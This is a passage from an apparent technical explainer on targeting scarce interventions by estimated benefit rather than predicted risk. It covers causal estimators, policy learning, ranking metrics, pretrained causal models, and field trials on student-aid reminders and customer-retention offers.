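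Errors in predicting risk also matter, because the relevant ρ is the one for the score the agency actually has. Yadlowsky, Fleming and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, note that risk scores can often draw on more data than benefit estimates can, so a risk-based approach may be better where benefit is correlated with risk. They call for testing whether the risk-based approach is better.

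The formula can be badly misleading when the relationship between risk and benefit is curved. In the example above with risks ranging evenly from 0 to 100 percent and a constant log-odds shift, the correlation between risk and benefit is about 0.1, so the formula predicts that risk-based targeting will do slightly better than a lottery. Risk-based targeting did much worse, because the places went to people whose risk was above the level where benefit peaks. An agency that suspects a curve should look at the average benefit among the people it would select.

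### When a forecast is enough

Kleinberg and colleagues contrast the decision to carry an umbrella with the decision to pay for a rain dance in a drought. Both depend on rain, but only the rain dance requires knowing what causes it. Let D be the decision, Y the outcome and u(D, Y) the payoff. The effect of the decision on the payoff has two parts:

du/dD = ∂u/∂D + (∂u/∂Y)(∂Y/∂D)

The term ∂u/∂D is the value of the decision with the outcome held fixed. It depends on the outcome, so computing it requires a forecast of Y. The other term is the value of changing the outcome, which requires an estimate of the decision's causal effect on Y. Carrying an umbrella doesn't change the weather, so ∂Y/∂D is zero and a forecast is enough. A rain dance is useful only if it brings rain, so ∂u/∂D is zero and only the causal term remains.

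By this test, most interventions that agencies ration are closer to rain dances. Tutoring and reminders, for example, are useful because they change what happens. Joint replacement, the earlier example, is closer to an umbrella, because its value depends on how long the patient lives. Kleinberg and colleagues excluded deaths in the month after surgery, which the operation itself might have caused. They then simulated giving the operations of the riskiest 10 percent of Medicare recipients to eligible patients with lower risk. In the simulation, this averted 10,512 futile operations a year, but it also postponed surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived the year. High risk lowers a patient's priority here, and the forecast is useful because doctors already know how survival affects the value of surgery.

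A forecast can also be enough when the intervention does change the outcome, provided it works for everyone. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (Liu, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of this. In its model, several hidden yes-or-no conditions determine a person's outcome. A planner who knows how they determine it can measure something about the person and then change at most one condition, at a cost. An action is *sufficient* if it guarantees a good outcome whatever the person's other conditions. If such an action exists, no single measurement is more useful than a perfect forecast of the outcome. If none exists, some other measurement is strictly more useful than the forecast, as long as acting costs less than a good outcome is worth.

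In terms of potential outcomes, a sufficient action makes Y(1) equal to 1 for everyone. The benefit is then 1 − E[Y(0) | X = x], which is the baseline risk. This is the constant-fraction case with k equal to 100 percent.

In their simplest example, a student stays in college only if they meet two hidden conditions, knowing enough calculus and not being overworked at a job. A quarter of students fail each condition, independently of the other. Out of 1,600 students, 900 have neither problem, 300 lack only calculus, 300 are only overworked, and 100 have both problems. The college can offer a student either tutoring or financial aid. Each fixes one problem and costs half of what keeping a student is worth.

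A perfect forecast identifies the 700 students who will leave. Tutoring all of them would keep 300 but cost as much as 350 retained students are worth, so the college would do better to tutor no one. A calculus test is a worse forecast, since it misses the 300 students whose only problem is overwork. But tutoring the 400 who fail it keeps the same 300 students and costs only as much as 200 are worth. The best option is what Liu, Barocas and colleagues call a *pivotal* measurement, which here identifies the 300 students whose only obstacle is calculus and lowers the cost to the worth of 150. They suggest that in financial aid, a federal Pell grant comes close to being a pivotal measurement, because it indicates both exceptional financial need and good academic standing.

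When help is cheaper, the forecast becomes useful, but it still isn't the best thing to measure. If tutoring and aid cost a fifth of what a retained student is worth, the forecast yields a net gain equivalent to 160 retained students, while the calculus test and the pivotal measurement yield 280 each. Combining the forecast with other measurements doesn't generally make it one of the best choices either, though there are exceptions. For example, if no student had both problems, the forecast and the pivotal measurement together would be as good as any other pair.

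Liu, Barocas and colleagues conclude that outcome prediction almost never leads to the best measurement for intervening. Their standard is demanding because their planner can measure any combination of the hidden conditions. The standard is lower for an agency that has to rank people using the records it already holds. Suppose a treatment works for a random 30 percent of the people at every level of risk. No sufficient action exists, and a test that identified the responders would be extremely valuable. Without that test, ranking by risk is still the best available rule, because expected benefit is 30 percent of risk for every group the agency can distinguish.

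### How much risk-based targeting can lose

Few interventions work for everyone, but some may work consistently enough to justify ranking people by risk alone. In Los Angeles County, researchers used service records to predict who would become homeless, so that outreach workers could offer those people cash. Liu, Raji and colleagues argue that prediction alone would be adequate in this case if the money prevents homelessness so effectively that differences between recipients hardly matter.

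The limit τ(x) ≤ r(x) makes this argument more precise. No group can gain more than its total baseline risk, and no group of the same size has more baseline risk than the group ranked highest by an accurate risk model. So if the intervention prevents a fraction k of the bad outcomes in that top group, no other rule with the same budget can prevent more than 1/k times as many. If the cash prevented 80 percent of the predicted cases of homelessness, even a rule based on perfect knowledge of benefit could prevent at most 25 percent more. If it prevented 5 percent, a better rule might prevent up to twenty times as many, so the bound would give almost no assurance that ranking by risk was close to the best choice. An agency could estimate k with a randomized trial that included only its highest-risk applicants.

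Often an agency's only evidence of an intervention's effect is a published study of a different population. In *Maximizing Intervention Effectiveness*, Gupta, Han and colleagues (2020) prove performance guarantees for common practice in this situation and for their own alternative. According to Sharma and Wilder, the paper bounds the performance of scoring rules, including risk-based ones, when treatments are benign. The alternative uses robust optimization, which chooses the group that would do best under the least favorable effects consistent with the evidence. In practice, this penalizes choosing a group whose demographic makeup differs from the study population's, because the published effect is a less reliable guide for that group.

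Gupta, Han and colleagues compared the approaches using data from a large teaching hospital that wanted to use case management to reduce emergency department visits by Medicaid patients. Their method did significantly better than common practice, particularly when patients' responses to treatment varied widely.

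## How benefit is estimated and how a targeting rule is scored

Each old record shows how a person fared, which gives a risk model a label to learn from. The label for a benefit model would be the difference between a person's outcomes with and without the intervention, Y(1) − Y(0), but no record contains both outcomes. Statisticians therefore estimate benefit by comparing people who got the intervention with similar people who did not, and they score targeting rules in much the same way.

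### When a comparison reveals benefit

Let T be 1 for people who got the intervention and 0 for those who did not. Under the conditions that Liu and colleagues set out, the benefit for people with characteristics x is a difference between two averages in the data:

τ(x) = E[Y | T = 1, X = x] − E[Y | T = 0, X = x]

*Unconfoundedness* means that, among people with the same characteristics, who gets the intervention is unrelated to how they would fare with or without it. Randomization guarantees this. An analyst using ordinary records has to assume it, and collecting more records doesn't help to check it, because the records would look the same whether the intervention worked or caseworkers picked applicants with better prospects.

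*Overlap* requires that e(x), the share of people with characteristics x who got the intervention, lies strictly between 0 and 1. If everyone with those characteristics got it, there is nobody to compare them with. Estimates become fragile well before that point. *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) bases a simulation on a table that divides people by eight yes-or-no characteristics. One group in the table has 15 people, only one of them treated, and an estimated effect of +36 percentage points. Another has eight people, also with one treated, and an estimated effect of −43 points. If the treated person in either group had had the other outcome, that group's estimate would have moved by 100 points.

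*No interference* requires that one person's outcome doesn't depend on who else gets the intervention. Job-search help violates this if it moves one applicant ahead of another for the same vacancy, because the comparison then includes the other applicant's loss as part of the benefit. The intervention must also be the same for everyone who gets it, or the estimate will mix the effects of different versions.

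### Subtracting one outcome model from another

The simplest method trains one model on the people who got the intervention and another on those who did not. It then predicts both outcomes for each person and subtracts:

τ̂(x) = m̂₁(x) − m̂₀(x)

Machine-learning researchers call this a *T-learner*. Its weakness is that each model is fitted to predict outcomes, and the difference between their predictions contains the errors of both. In the earlier four-group example, the standard deviation across people is 26 points for baseline risk and 3.7 points for benefit. If each model is typically off by 5 points, independently of the other, the difference is typically off by 7. Errors of 5 points barely change the ranking by risk, but errors of 7 points are larger than the differences in benefit that the agency wants to find.

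An *S-learner* trains a single model with T as one more column, then predicts each person's outcome twice, with T set to 1 and to 0. If the intervention matters much less than the other columns, the model may largely ignore it. Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026), in *Causal Foundation Models*, tested such methods on two datasets built from records of a job-training program, with simulated outcomes so that the true effects were known. The S-learner's estimate of the average effect was off by 97 percent of the true value on one dataset and 71 percent on the other. The T-learner's estimates were off by 28 and 4 percent. An *X-learner*, which uses each group's model to fill in the other group's missing outcomes and trains on the resulting differences, was off by 89 percent on both.

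### The doubly robust score

A more careful method computes a score for each person before it looks for patterns. The *doubly robust score* is:

Γ = m̂₁(X) − m̂₀(X) + T (Y − m̂₁(X)) / e(X) − (1 − T) (Y − m̂₀(X)) / (1 − e(X))

The first two terms are the T-learner's estimate. The remaining terms correct this estimate using the relevant model's error in predicting the person's recorded outcome. The correction divides that error by e(X) or 1 − e(X) because the outcome that model predicts is observed for only that share of similar people.

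Take a trial that gives the intervention to half the people, and a person from group B. The models correctly predict a 60 percent chance of a good outcome with the intervention and 50 percent without. If this person got the intervention and did well, the score is 0.60 − 0.50 + (1 − 0.60) / 0.5 = 0.90. There are four possibilities:

| What happened | Doubly robust score |
|---|---|
| Intervention, good outcome | 0.10 + 0.40 / 0.5 = 0.90 |
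| Intervention, bad outcome | 0.10 − 0.60 / 0.5 = −1.10 |
| No intervention, good outcome | 0.10 − 0.50 / 0.5 = −0.90 |
| No intervention, bad outcome | 0.10 + 0.50 / 0.5 = 1.10 |

None of these scores is a believable estimate for one person, and a gain of 110 percentage points is impossible. But 60 percent of people with the intervention do well, compared with 50 percent of those without it, so the scores average 0.10, the true benefit.

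The name refers to the score staying right on average when one of the models is wrong. Suppose m̂₁ predicts 80 percent instead of 60, which implies a benefit of 30 points. The scores of people who got the intervention now average −0.10 and those of the others average 0.30, but the overall average is still 0.10. The score is also right on average if e(X) is wrong but the outcome models are correct, because the errors of correct models cancel out. If both are wrong, the score is no longer guaranteed to be right on average. No version of the score protects against confounding.

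The drawback is that the scores are noisy. Those in the table have a standard deviation of about 1, so estimating the average benefit for people like those in group B with a standard error of 2 percentage points requires roughly 2,450 of them.

An analyst estimates τ(x) by regressing the scores on people's characteristics, a method known as the *DR-learner*. Sharma and Wilder regressed the scores on baseline risk alone to draw their curves of benefit against risk. They calculated each person's score with models trained on other people. They also estimated e(X) from the data, even though trials fix it in advance, because this can make the scores less noisy.

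### Causal forests

A *causal forest* averages many decision trees that split people by treatment effect instead of by outcome. In the four-group example, an ordinary tree, which splits by outcome, would first separate A and B, with an average risk of 65 percent, from C and D, with 20 percent. A causal tree that could combine groups freely would first separate B and C, with an average benefit of 9.5 points, from A and D, with 2.5 points. It would then keep splitting until the groups reached a minimum size.

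Athey and colleagues grew 3,000 such trees for the student-aid reminders, each on a random resample of the students. To estimate the benefit for a student with characteristics x, the forest counts how often each student in the trial lands in the same final group as x. These counts serve as weights, wᵢ(x), in a comparison between students who got reminders and students who did not:

τ̂(x) = Σ_{Tᵢ=1} wᵢ(x) Yᵢ / Σ_{Tᵢ=1} wᵢ(x) − Σ_{Tᵢ=0} wᵢ(x) Yᵢ / Σ_{Tᵢ=0} wᵢ(x)

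A tree built to find large differences in effect will also find some that are due to chance alone. *Honest* sample splitting guards against this by using some people's outcomes to choose the splits and other people's to estimate the effects. Wager and Athey proved in 2018 that honest estimates approach the true effects as the sample grows, with errors that follow a bell curve.

Athey and colleagues warn that these guarantees may be useful only in very large samples. When few students resemble x, the forest also uses data from less similar students, which pulls the estimate towards the overall average. When true effects hardly vary, the estimates still vary by chance. The researchers therefore used the forest only to rank students, and tested the ranking separately. Hybrid rules, which estimate benefit as a simple function of predicted risk, also limit the noise.

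### Searching for the rule itself

To allocate a limited budget well, an analyst needs to identify who would benefit most, which doesn't require an accurate estimate of everyone's benefit. Suppose the analyst's estimates for the four groups were all half of the true benefit. Their root-mean-square error would be 3.5 points, but the analyst would still give 100 places to group B, which is the best choice. Estimates of 4, 9, 10 and 1 points would have an error of only 0.7 points, but they would lead the analyst to choose C over B and avert one fewer bad outcome.

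*Direct policy learning* skips the estimate of τ(x). The agency fixes a set Π of acceptable rules, such as all decision trees that ask at most two questions. It then picks the rule in Π with the highest estimated gain among those that stay within the budget:

π̂ = argmax over π in Π of (1/n) Σ π(Xᵢ) Γᵢ

Without a budget, this becomes a classification problem. The sign of each score determines whether it counts for or against treating people of that kind, and its size determines how much it counts. In the table above, a person who went without the intervention and had a bad outcome counts in favor of treatment with a weight of 1.10.

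*Who Should Be Treated?* (Kitagawa and Tetenov, 2018) analyzes this approach for experiments, where the experimenter knows each person's chance of treatment. It proves a bound on how far the chosen rule falls short of the best rule in Π, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and grows with the complexity of the rules in Π. *Policy Learning With Observational Data* (Athey and Wager, 2021) uses doubly robust scores to obtain similar guarantees when the analyst has to estimate the chances of treatment from records.

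An agency can restrict Π to rules that caseworkers can read, or to rules that don't use characteristics the law forbids it to use. But the guarantee is only relative to Π. If Π contained only cut-offs on baseline risk, even a perfect search would give the 100 places to group A and avert 4 bad outcomes instead of 10.

Training a model on the quality of the decisions it leads to is also called *decision-aware learning*, which Liu and colleagues list as an alternative to pure prediction. A mild version keeps the same method and changes only the criterion for choosing its settings. Athey and colleagues chose the minimum group size in their forest once to reduce squared error and once to raise the value of targeting. The results hardly changed when they varied the settings further. That is reassuring for this trial, but it tests only how a forest's settings were chosen and doesn't test a search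 over rules.

### Scoring a rule that nobody has used

A randomized trial can show how a rule would have performed even if nobody followed it. Some people in the trial happened to get exactly what the rule would have given them. Their outcomes, weighted to stand for everyone else, give an estimate of the rule's policy value:

E[Y(π)] = E[π(X) T Y / e(X) + (1 − π(X)) (1 − T) Y / (1 − e(X))]

This is *inverse-probability weighting*, which goes back to an estimator Horvitz and Thompson published in 1952. Suppose a trial treated half of each of the four groups, and the agency wants to score the rule "treat only group B". The people whose treatment matched the rule are the 50 in group B who got the intervention and the 50 in each other group who did not. Of these, 20 + 40 + 15 + 5 = 80 had a bad outcome. Each person counts double, so the estimate is 160 bad outcomes among 400 people. Without any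 intervention there would be 170, so the rule averts 10, the same figure as before.

When a trial assigns people to groups in unequal shares, their outcomes get unequal weights. In the 2018 reminder trial, 10 percent of the students in an early batch and 25 percent of those in a late batch got no reminders, so each student without reminders counts ten times in the early batch and four times in the late one. A few unusual outcomes can therefore move the result. Replacing the weighted outcomes with doubly robust scores reduces this noise. Athey and colleagues and Sharma and Wilder both used these scores to evaluate their rules.

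The same formula can be used on ordinary records with an estimated e(X), but any confounding then biases both the benefit model and the rule's score.

### Curves and their summaries

A rule's value depends on the budget, so analysts often score a ranking at every budget. They plot the average outcome against the share of people treated, starting from the top of the ranking. A lottery gives a straight line, and a useful ranking gives a curve above it. Marketing researchers call this an *uplift curve*, and the *Qini curve* is closely related. *CausalPFN* (Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues, 2025) defines a normalized Qini curve, whose height at budget q is the gain from treating the top fraction q of people divided by the gain from treating everyone. The area under this curve is the Qini score, which is 0.5 for a lottery.

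Yadlowsky and colleagues' *rank-weighted average treatment effect* begins with a different curve:

TOC(q) = (average effect among the top q) − (average effect among everyone)

A weighted average of TOC(q) over all budgets gives a single number, which is zero for a lottery. Equal weights stress the top of the ranking, because the people there count at every budget. Weights proportional to q give a version of the Qini score. The table applies these measures to the four-group example, along with the AUC:

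| Ranking | AUC for bad outcomes | Averted with 100 places | Qini score | Rank-weighted effect, equal weights (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By benefit | 0.59 | 10 | 0.67 | 2.7 |
| By baseline risk | 0.79 | 4 | 0.55 | 0.0 |
| Lottery | 0.50 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.0 |

The risk ranking has a much higher AUC because the AUC compares scores only with recorded outcomes. Calculating an AUC for benefit would require labels showing who benefited, and those labels don't exist.

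The summaries also give different results. The Qini score ranks targeting by risk above the lottery because it includes larger budgets, where ranking by risk does well. That would mislead an agency with only 100 places. The rank-weighted effect, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking, shows no advantage for ranking by risk. An agency that knows its budget should check the curve at that budget before any area-based summary.

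Qini scores are also fragile when the outcome is an amount, such as income. *UpliftBench* (2026) constructs a case with 12 people, one of whom was untreated and had a very large outcome. The Qini score ranks a nearly random model above a nearly correct one, and removing that person reverses the order. On a standard benchmark with continuous outcomes, ranking models by the area under the uplift curve tracked the accuracy of their estimated effects, but ranking them by Qini score did not.

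A simpler check sorts people into four equal groups by predicted benefit and compares treated with untreated people within each group. In the 2017 reminder trial, with predictions based on information from before the semester, the effect was about 5 percentage points smaller in the two groups with the lowest predictions than in the other two. In 2018, the effect was about 7 points smaller in the lowest group than in the other three. In one of the four analyses, the measured effects did not rise steadily with the predictions.

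Another check is a calibration regression, which compares the sizes of predicted and measured differences. A slope of 1 means that they match, and a slope of 0 means that they are unrelated. Athey and colleagues found slopes between 0.55 and 0.79, all significantly above zero. Where the forest predicted a difference of 10 points, the difference estimated from the trial was therefore roughly 6 to 8. Overstating every difference by the same factor doesn't change the ranking, but it matters to an agency deciding whether the last person on the list gains enough to justify the cost.

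### How reused data inflates a rule's score

An analyst who builds a targeting rule and scores it on the same people will usually find a gain, even if none exists. For example, suppose a trial tests an intervention that does nothing for anyone. It covers 1,000 people in 20 groups of 50, with half of each group treated, and everyone has a 50 percent chance of a good outcome. Each group's measured effect has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. If the analyst picks the five groups with the largest measured effects, those effects will average about 17 points, but the expected effect in new people from the same groups is zero.

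The remedy is to score the rule on people whose outcomes were not used to build it. Setting aside a test set does this but leaves less data for training. *Cross-fitting* uses everyone for both training and scoring. Athey and colleagues divided their students into ten parts, or folds. They trained a forest on nine, ranked the students in the tenth, scored that ranking, and repeated the process for each fold. The ten forests differ slightly, so the result is the average value of ten similar rules, not the value of one final rule. Reusing held-out data can also bias the score. If an agency scores fifty rules on the same test set and reports the best, it is again scoring a rule on data that helped select it, though the problem is smaller.

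Reusing data can also spoil the models inside a doubly robust score. Weckstein, Dahabreh and colleagues (2026), in *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?*, tested this with TabPFN, a neural network pretrained to predict from tables of data. They simulated studies in which the true average effect was known and counted how often a 95 percent confidence interval contained it. With 200 people and no cross-fitting, intervals based on TabPFN contained the true effect only 66 percent of the time. The network had apparently memorized which people got the treatment, so its estimates of e(X) were too extreme. In some settings the intervals contained the true effect close to 95 percent of the time even without cross-fitting, but an analyst can't tell from a real dataset whether that would be the case.

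### Models pretrained on simulated effects

Most of these methods are trained from scratch on each new dataset, but *causal foundation models* are first trained on simulations. A simulation can supply both potential outcomes for every simulated person, which provides the training label that real data lacks.

Balazadeh and colleagues built CausalPFN by training a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on many tables that they took from a library of real datasets or generated artificially. In each table, they used some columns as characteristics and relabeled two others as the expected outcomes with and without treatment. They then used a random function of the characteristics to set each simulated person's chance of treatment, and kept in the table only the outcome that matched the treatment. The transformer learned to predict the hidden expected outcomes. It can estimate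 benefits in a new dataset within seconds or minutes, without further training.

This approach still requires the estimation conditions to hold. In every simulated table, treatment depends only on characteristics included in the network's input, so unconfoundedness holds by construction. The simulations therefore don't cover cases such as a caseworker assigning treatment based on an unrecorded impression from an interview. Balazadeh and colleagues prove that, with enough data, estimates of this kind approach the truth if and only if no two simulated worlds produce the same records but have different treatment effects.

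On 310 datasets with known effects, CausalPFN had an average rank of 2.3 among the methods tested, ahead of the T-learner at 3.6. The evidence on targeting is weaker, and comes from Qini scores on six tasks from five randomized marketing trials, scaled so that the best method on each task got 1. CausalPFN had the highest average, 0.952, against 0.944 for the X-learner. But it came first in only one task, a trial by the retailer Lenta, where the other methods scored between 0.64 and 0.78. Without that trial, the averages are 0.942 for CausalPFN and 0.978 for the X-learner. CausalPFN also performed worse on full tables of about a million customers than on samples of 50,000.

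Stith and colleagues, one of whom also worked on CausalPFN, compared three of these models with conventional methods after extensive tuning. CausalPFN and the T-learner were about equally accurate, but CausalPFN took 18 seconds and the T-learner half an hour. The other two models, Do-PFN and CausalFM, recovered only a small fraction of the average effect because they shrank their estimates towards zero.

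Other tests favor combining a pretrained predictor with an explicit causal method. Jung, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects*, simulated 40 worlds and varied which variables were available to the models. No causal foundation model did best throughout. When the confounders were observed, the most accurate method was a DR-learner that used TabPFN for its predictions. On a separate benchmark with real characteristics and simulated outcomes, this combination had a mean squared error of 1.2, compared with 3.2 for CausalPFN and 8.3 for a causal forest. The choice of causal method also mattered. On a benchmark based on job-training records, TabPFN's error was about ten times as large inside an X-learner as inside a DR-learner.

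Jung and colleagues also changed the simulated worlds to see whether the estimates responded correctly. CausalPFN's estimates changed by a relatively large amount when the confounding was reversed, even though the true effects stayed the same. When the researchers doubled part of the mechanism, which doubled the true effects, Do-PFN's estimates tracked the change poorly.

To test the methods on real data, they took three randomized trials, one of HIV drugs and two of bonuses for finding a job, and chose an outcome that researchers had measured before treatment began. Treatment cannot affect such an outcome, so any estimated benefit is an error. An S-learner with TabPFN did best in two of the trials and CausalFM in the third. These results need care because the test does not detect missed benefits, so a method that shrinks every effect towards zero will do very well. CausalFM shrank effects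 this way in Stith and colleagues' benchmark, and the same S-learner had a large error on the job-training records.

CausalPFN and Do-PFN learn from one outcome per simulated person at a time, although the simulation contains both. In *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks*, Danisman, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on both outcomes together. If luck affects both of a person's outcomes in the same direction, it cancels in the difference, so the model can learn the effect from fewer examples. The new models were more accurate than the originals in most settings. With unlimited training data, they would lose their advantage in estimating τ(x) but would still better describe how much gains vary among individuals with the same characteristics.

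*Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) presents a correction for the bias that training simulations introduce into estimates of the average effect. The correction adds a model of who gets treated, much as the doubly robust score does, so the simulations' influence fades as real data accumulates.

Most of these tests measure errors in estimated effect sizes, whereas Qini scores from trials measure how well the estimates rank people. On marketing data with up to 50,000 people, *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports high Qini scores for its predictor when used inside a T-learner or S-learner, although an older version remained more accurate on simulated effects. CausalPFN, Do-PFN and CausalFM all train on outcomes or effects, not on the value of the resulting decisions.

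## Trials of reminders and customer retention offers

According to Athey and colleagues, few researchers had tested risk-based targeting against benefit-based targeting before 2018. Their analysis of student-aid reminders is one of the most detailed tests. Much of the other evidence comes from marketing, where companies try to keep customers from leaving.

### Reminding students to renew their aid

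College students in the United States have to renew their Free Application for Federal Student Aid every year. In 2017, the behavioral design organization ideas42 and the City University of New York ran a trial with 25,167 students at three community colleges who had not renewed by February. They sent a randomly chosen half extra emails and text messages before the priority deadline of June 30. One text said that many people finish the form in half an hour, another gave the opening hours of a campus lab with free help, and a later one warned that students who didn't renew would probably pay more for college. The other half got only the college's usual emails.

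Of the students without extra reminders, 37 percent filed by the deadline. The reminders raised this by 6.4 percentage points (standard error 0.6). In a larger trial in 2018, with 40,638 students at five colleges, reminders raised filing from 38 to 50 percent. Athey and colleagues compared targeting rules only on the 2017 students, because about one student in seven went without reminders in 2018, too few for the comparison.

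The table shows what would have happened if the colleges had been able to remind only half of the students. The full gain is the increase in filing from reminding everyone.

| Who gets the reminders | Students filing by the deadline | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 36.5% | 0% |
| Half least likely to file (risk-based) | about 38.5% | under a third |
| Random half | about 40% | 50% |
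| Half with the highest benefit, by causal forest | 41.2% | 68% (95% interval 60 to 77) |
| Half with the highest benefit, by a hybrid rule | about 41.7% | about 75% (67 to 84) |

Among 10,000 students, risk-based targeting would add about 200 early filers, a lottery about 345, the causal forest 470 and the hybrid rule nearly 520. This trial therefore gives strong evidence against ranking by risk, but weaker evidence that the hybrid rule does better than the forest, since the gap is about 50 students and the two intervals overlap. Athey and colleagues also tried several hybrid rules on the same students, so the best result is probably slightly too high.

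A college could also have reversed risk-based targeting and reminded the half of students most likely to file anyway. Reminding the less likely half produces under a third of the gain from reminding everyone, so reminding the likelier half must produce more than two-thirds. That is about as good as targeting with the causal forest, and when well over half of students could be reminded, starting with the likeliest filers did better than the forest.

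Reminders are wasted on people who will file without them, but the likelier half probably contained few such students and many who were undecided. The trial had excluded everyone who had already renewed by February, and only 37 percent of the rest filed on time without extra reminders. The less likely half would have included many who had dropped out of college during the year. They could still apply for aid, and reminders helped them, but less than they helped enrolled students. Enrollment doesn't explain everything, since the hybrid rule did substantially better than reminding enrolled students first.

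Athey and colleagues point out that both ways of using the forecast would have seemed plausible beforehand. The colleges could have trained the risk model on old records, but they needed the trial to learn whether to start with the students at highest or lowest predicted risk.

### How the hybrid rule works

The simplest hybrid rule starts with an ordinary risk model. Athey and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict each student's chance of filing without reminders, f̂(x). They then fitted a logistic regression to students with and without reminders:

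logit P(Y = 1) = a + b · logit f̂(x) + β · T

Here Y is 1 for students who filed by the deadline, and T is 1 for those who got reminders. The numbers a and b correct forecasts that are too high, too low or too extreme. As in the earlier log-odds model, the reminders shift everyone's log-odds by the same amount, β. The estimated benefit is therefore largest for students with middling forecasts, whom the rule ranks first. Athey and colleagues call this relationship U-shaped, but it is an inverted U.

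The rule did well partly because its regression has only three numbers to estimate from the trial, and the ranking hardly changes if β is wrong. The rule ranks students by how close their corrected log-odds are to −β/2. Doubling β from the earlier figure of 0.267 would move the top of the list only from students with a 46.7 percent chance of filing to those with a 43.4 percent chance.

The causal forest estimates how the effect varies with age, grades, credits and other characteristics without assuming a shape for that variation. Its estimates varied only moderately with the predicted chance of filing, so it missed part of the main pattern, which was built into the hybrid rule. The hybrid rule works only if that pattern is roughly right, and it can't distinguish between two students who have the same chance of filing but would respond differently.

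A fuller hybrid rule relaxes both restrictions. It converts the forest's benefit estimate τ̂(x) into log-odds and adds it to the regression. With f̃ = logit f̂(x) and g̃ = logit(f̂(x) + τ̂(x)) − logit f̂(x), the equation becomes:

logit P(Y = 1) = a + b · f̃ + c · g̃ + (β + β₁ · f̃ + β₂ · g̃) · T

If c, β₁ and β₂ are zero, the fuller rule reduces to the simple one. If b and β₂ are 1 and all the other coefficients are zero, it reproduces the forest's estimates. The fitted rule can fall anywhere between the two, and it gives g̃ little weight when the forest's estimates are mostly noise. On the real students, the fuller rule did about as well as the simple one or slightly worse, and better than the forest alone.

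To find out when each method does best, Athey and colleagues simulated trials with 22,192 students. They treated their estimates as the true effects, then increased or reduced how much those effects varied in log-odds. When the variation matched their estimates or was half as large, the simple rule did best and the fuller rule came close. When they doubled the variation, the forest did best at small budgets and the simple rule did well at large ones. When they tripled it, the forest and the fuller rule tied for best. With half as many students, the forest was clearly ahead only when effects varied very strongly.

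These results favor the fuller rule for an agency that does not know how much benefit varies, because that rule was never far behind the best method in the main simulations. An agency with a small trial has more reason to choose the simple rule.

### A retention campaign that drove customers away

Companies usually try to reduce *churn*, the loss of customers, by predicting who is about to leave and sending those people an offer. *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* (Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher, 2016) tested one kind of offer at a mobile phone company in South America, but did not select customers by predicted churn. The 64,147 customers in the experiment were paying for more usage than their monthly plan included. The company phoned 54,089 of them, chosen at random, and recommended a bigger plan that would have saved them money in each of the previous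 three months. Anyone who accepted within a month also got $15 of credit in each of the next three months.

Over those three months, 10.0 percent of the customers the company called left, compared with 6.4 percent of those it didn't call. Of the customers it called, 53,261 declined the offer, and 10.1 percent of them left. Only 828 accepted, and 5.9 percent of them left. Comparing only those who accepted with the customers who got no call would wrongly suggest that the campaign worked, because the customers who accepted had selected themselves and the comparison leaves out everyone who declined.

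Ascarza and colleagues suggest two explanations. A call about changing plans may overcome the inertia that keeps people with their provider. Customers who rejected the offer switched to other plans within the company more often than customers who got no call (8.2 versus 6.5 percent), and this difference remained after the researchers adjusted for who tends to reject offers. The call may also have drawn customers' attention to how much they had been overspending.

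The harm varied with how people had used their phones before the campaign:

| Usage before the campaign | Churn without the call | Churn with the call | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 6.3% | 10.9% | 4.6 |
| Rising | 6.6% | 9.0% | 2.4 |
| More variable | 6.7% | 11.5% | 4.8 |
| Less variable | 6.1% | 8.8% | 2.7 |

The researchers conclude that the campaign did the most harm to customers who were already more likely to leave. This fits earlier research, in which falling and variable usage predicted churn. It also fits a regression on all the customers in the experiment, but 84 percent of them got the call, so the regression partly reflects bad reactions to it. Among customers who got no call, those with falling usage were slightly less likely to leave than those with rising usage. In this experiment, then, the usage trend predicted who would react badly to a call much better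 than it predicted who would leave without one. The difference in reaction by usage trend is itself uncertain, because it was statistically significant only at the 10 percent level. The difference by usage variability was significant at the 5 percent level.

All four groups in the table lost more customers with the call than without it. For a company that cares about churn, the best rule based on these groups is to call nobody, whatever the budget.

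### Comparing churn risk with response to the offer

*Retention Futility* (Ascarza, 2018) used two more field experiments to test whether companies should target the customers most likely to leave. A membership organization in North America added a small gift to its renewal notices, and a mobile phone company in the Middle East texted customers an offer of extra credit if they topped up their accounts. Each experiment randomized who got the offer. Together they included over 14,000 customers, according to Ascarza in Harvard Business Review's *Research* (2021).

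Ascarza used random forests, adapted to estimate effects, to predict each customer's response to the offer. These predictions had little correlation with the customers' risk of leaving. At the phone company, for example, how recently customers had been active predicted their risk of leaving but not their response to the offer, while their data usage did predict their response. By the earlier measure, a correlation near zero means that ranking customers by risk does about as well as choosing them at random.

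Targeting customers by risk may have done worse than choosing them at random. Ascarza wrote in Harvard Business Review that the most responsive customers had almost no overlap with those at high risk. If risk and response were unrelated, about a fifth of the riskiest fifth would also be in the most responsive fifth. Almost no overlap suggests that the riskiest customers responded worse than average, and targeting them sometimes increased churn, according to a 2023 award citation from the American Marketing Association. At the membership organization, the gift made recent visitors more likely to renew, but it made people who hadn't visited in a long time less likely to renew. Ascarza suggests that the gift may have reminded them how little they used their membership.

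Targeting by response instead of risk lowered churn by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points, according to the American Marketing Association. Ascarza's article gives reductions of 5 and 8 percent and doesn't specify whether these are percentage points, so the size of the reduction is less clear than its direction. The comparison was a simulation based on the experimental data, as Grewal notes in *Ascarza's "Retention Futility"*. Simulation is a sound way to score a rule, as the previous section explained, but it is not the same as a company running both rules side by side.

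### Training a model on profit

A company that ranks customers by how much an offer reduces their churn can still lose money. Suppose an offer costs $10 per customer. It lowers one customer's chance of leaving by 10 percentage points, but keeping that customer is worth only $80, so the expected result is a loss of $2. For another customer, the offer lowers the chance of leaving by 3 points, but keeping this customer is worth $1,000, so the company expects to gain $20. In general, the *profit lift* from making the offer to a customer is:

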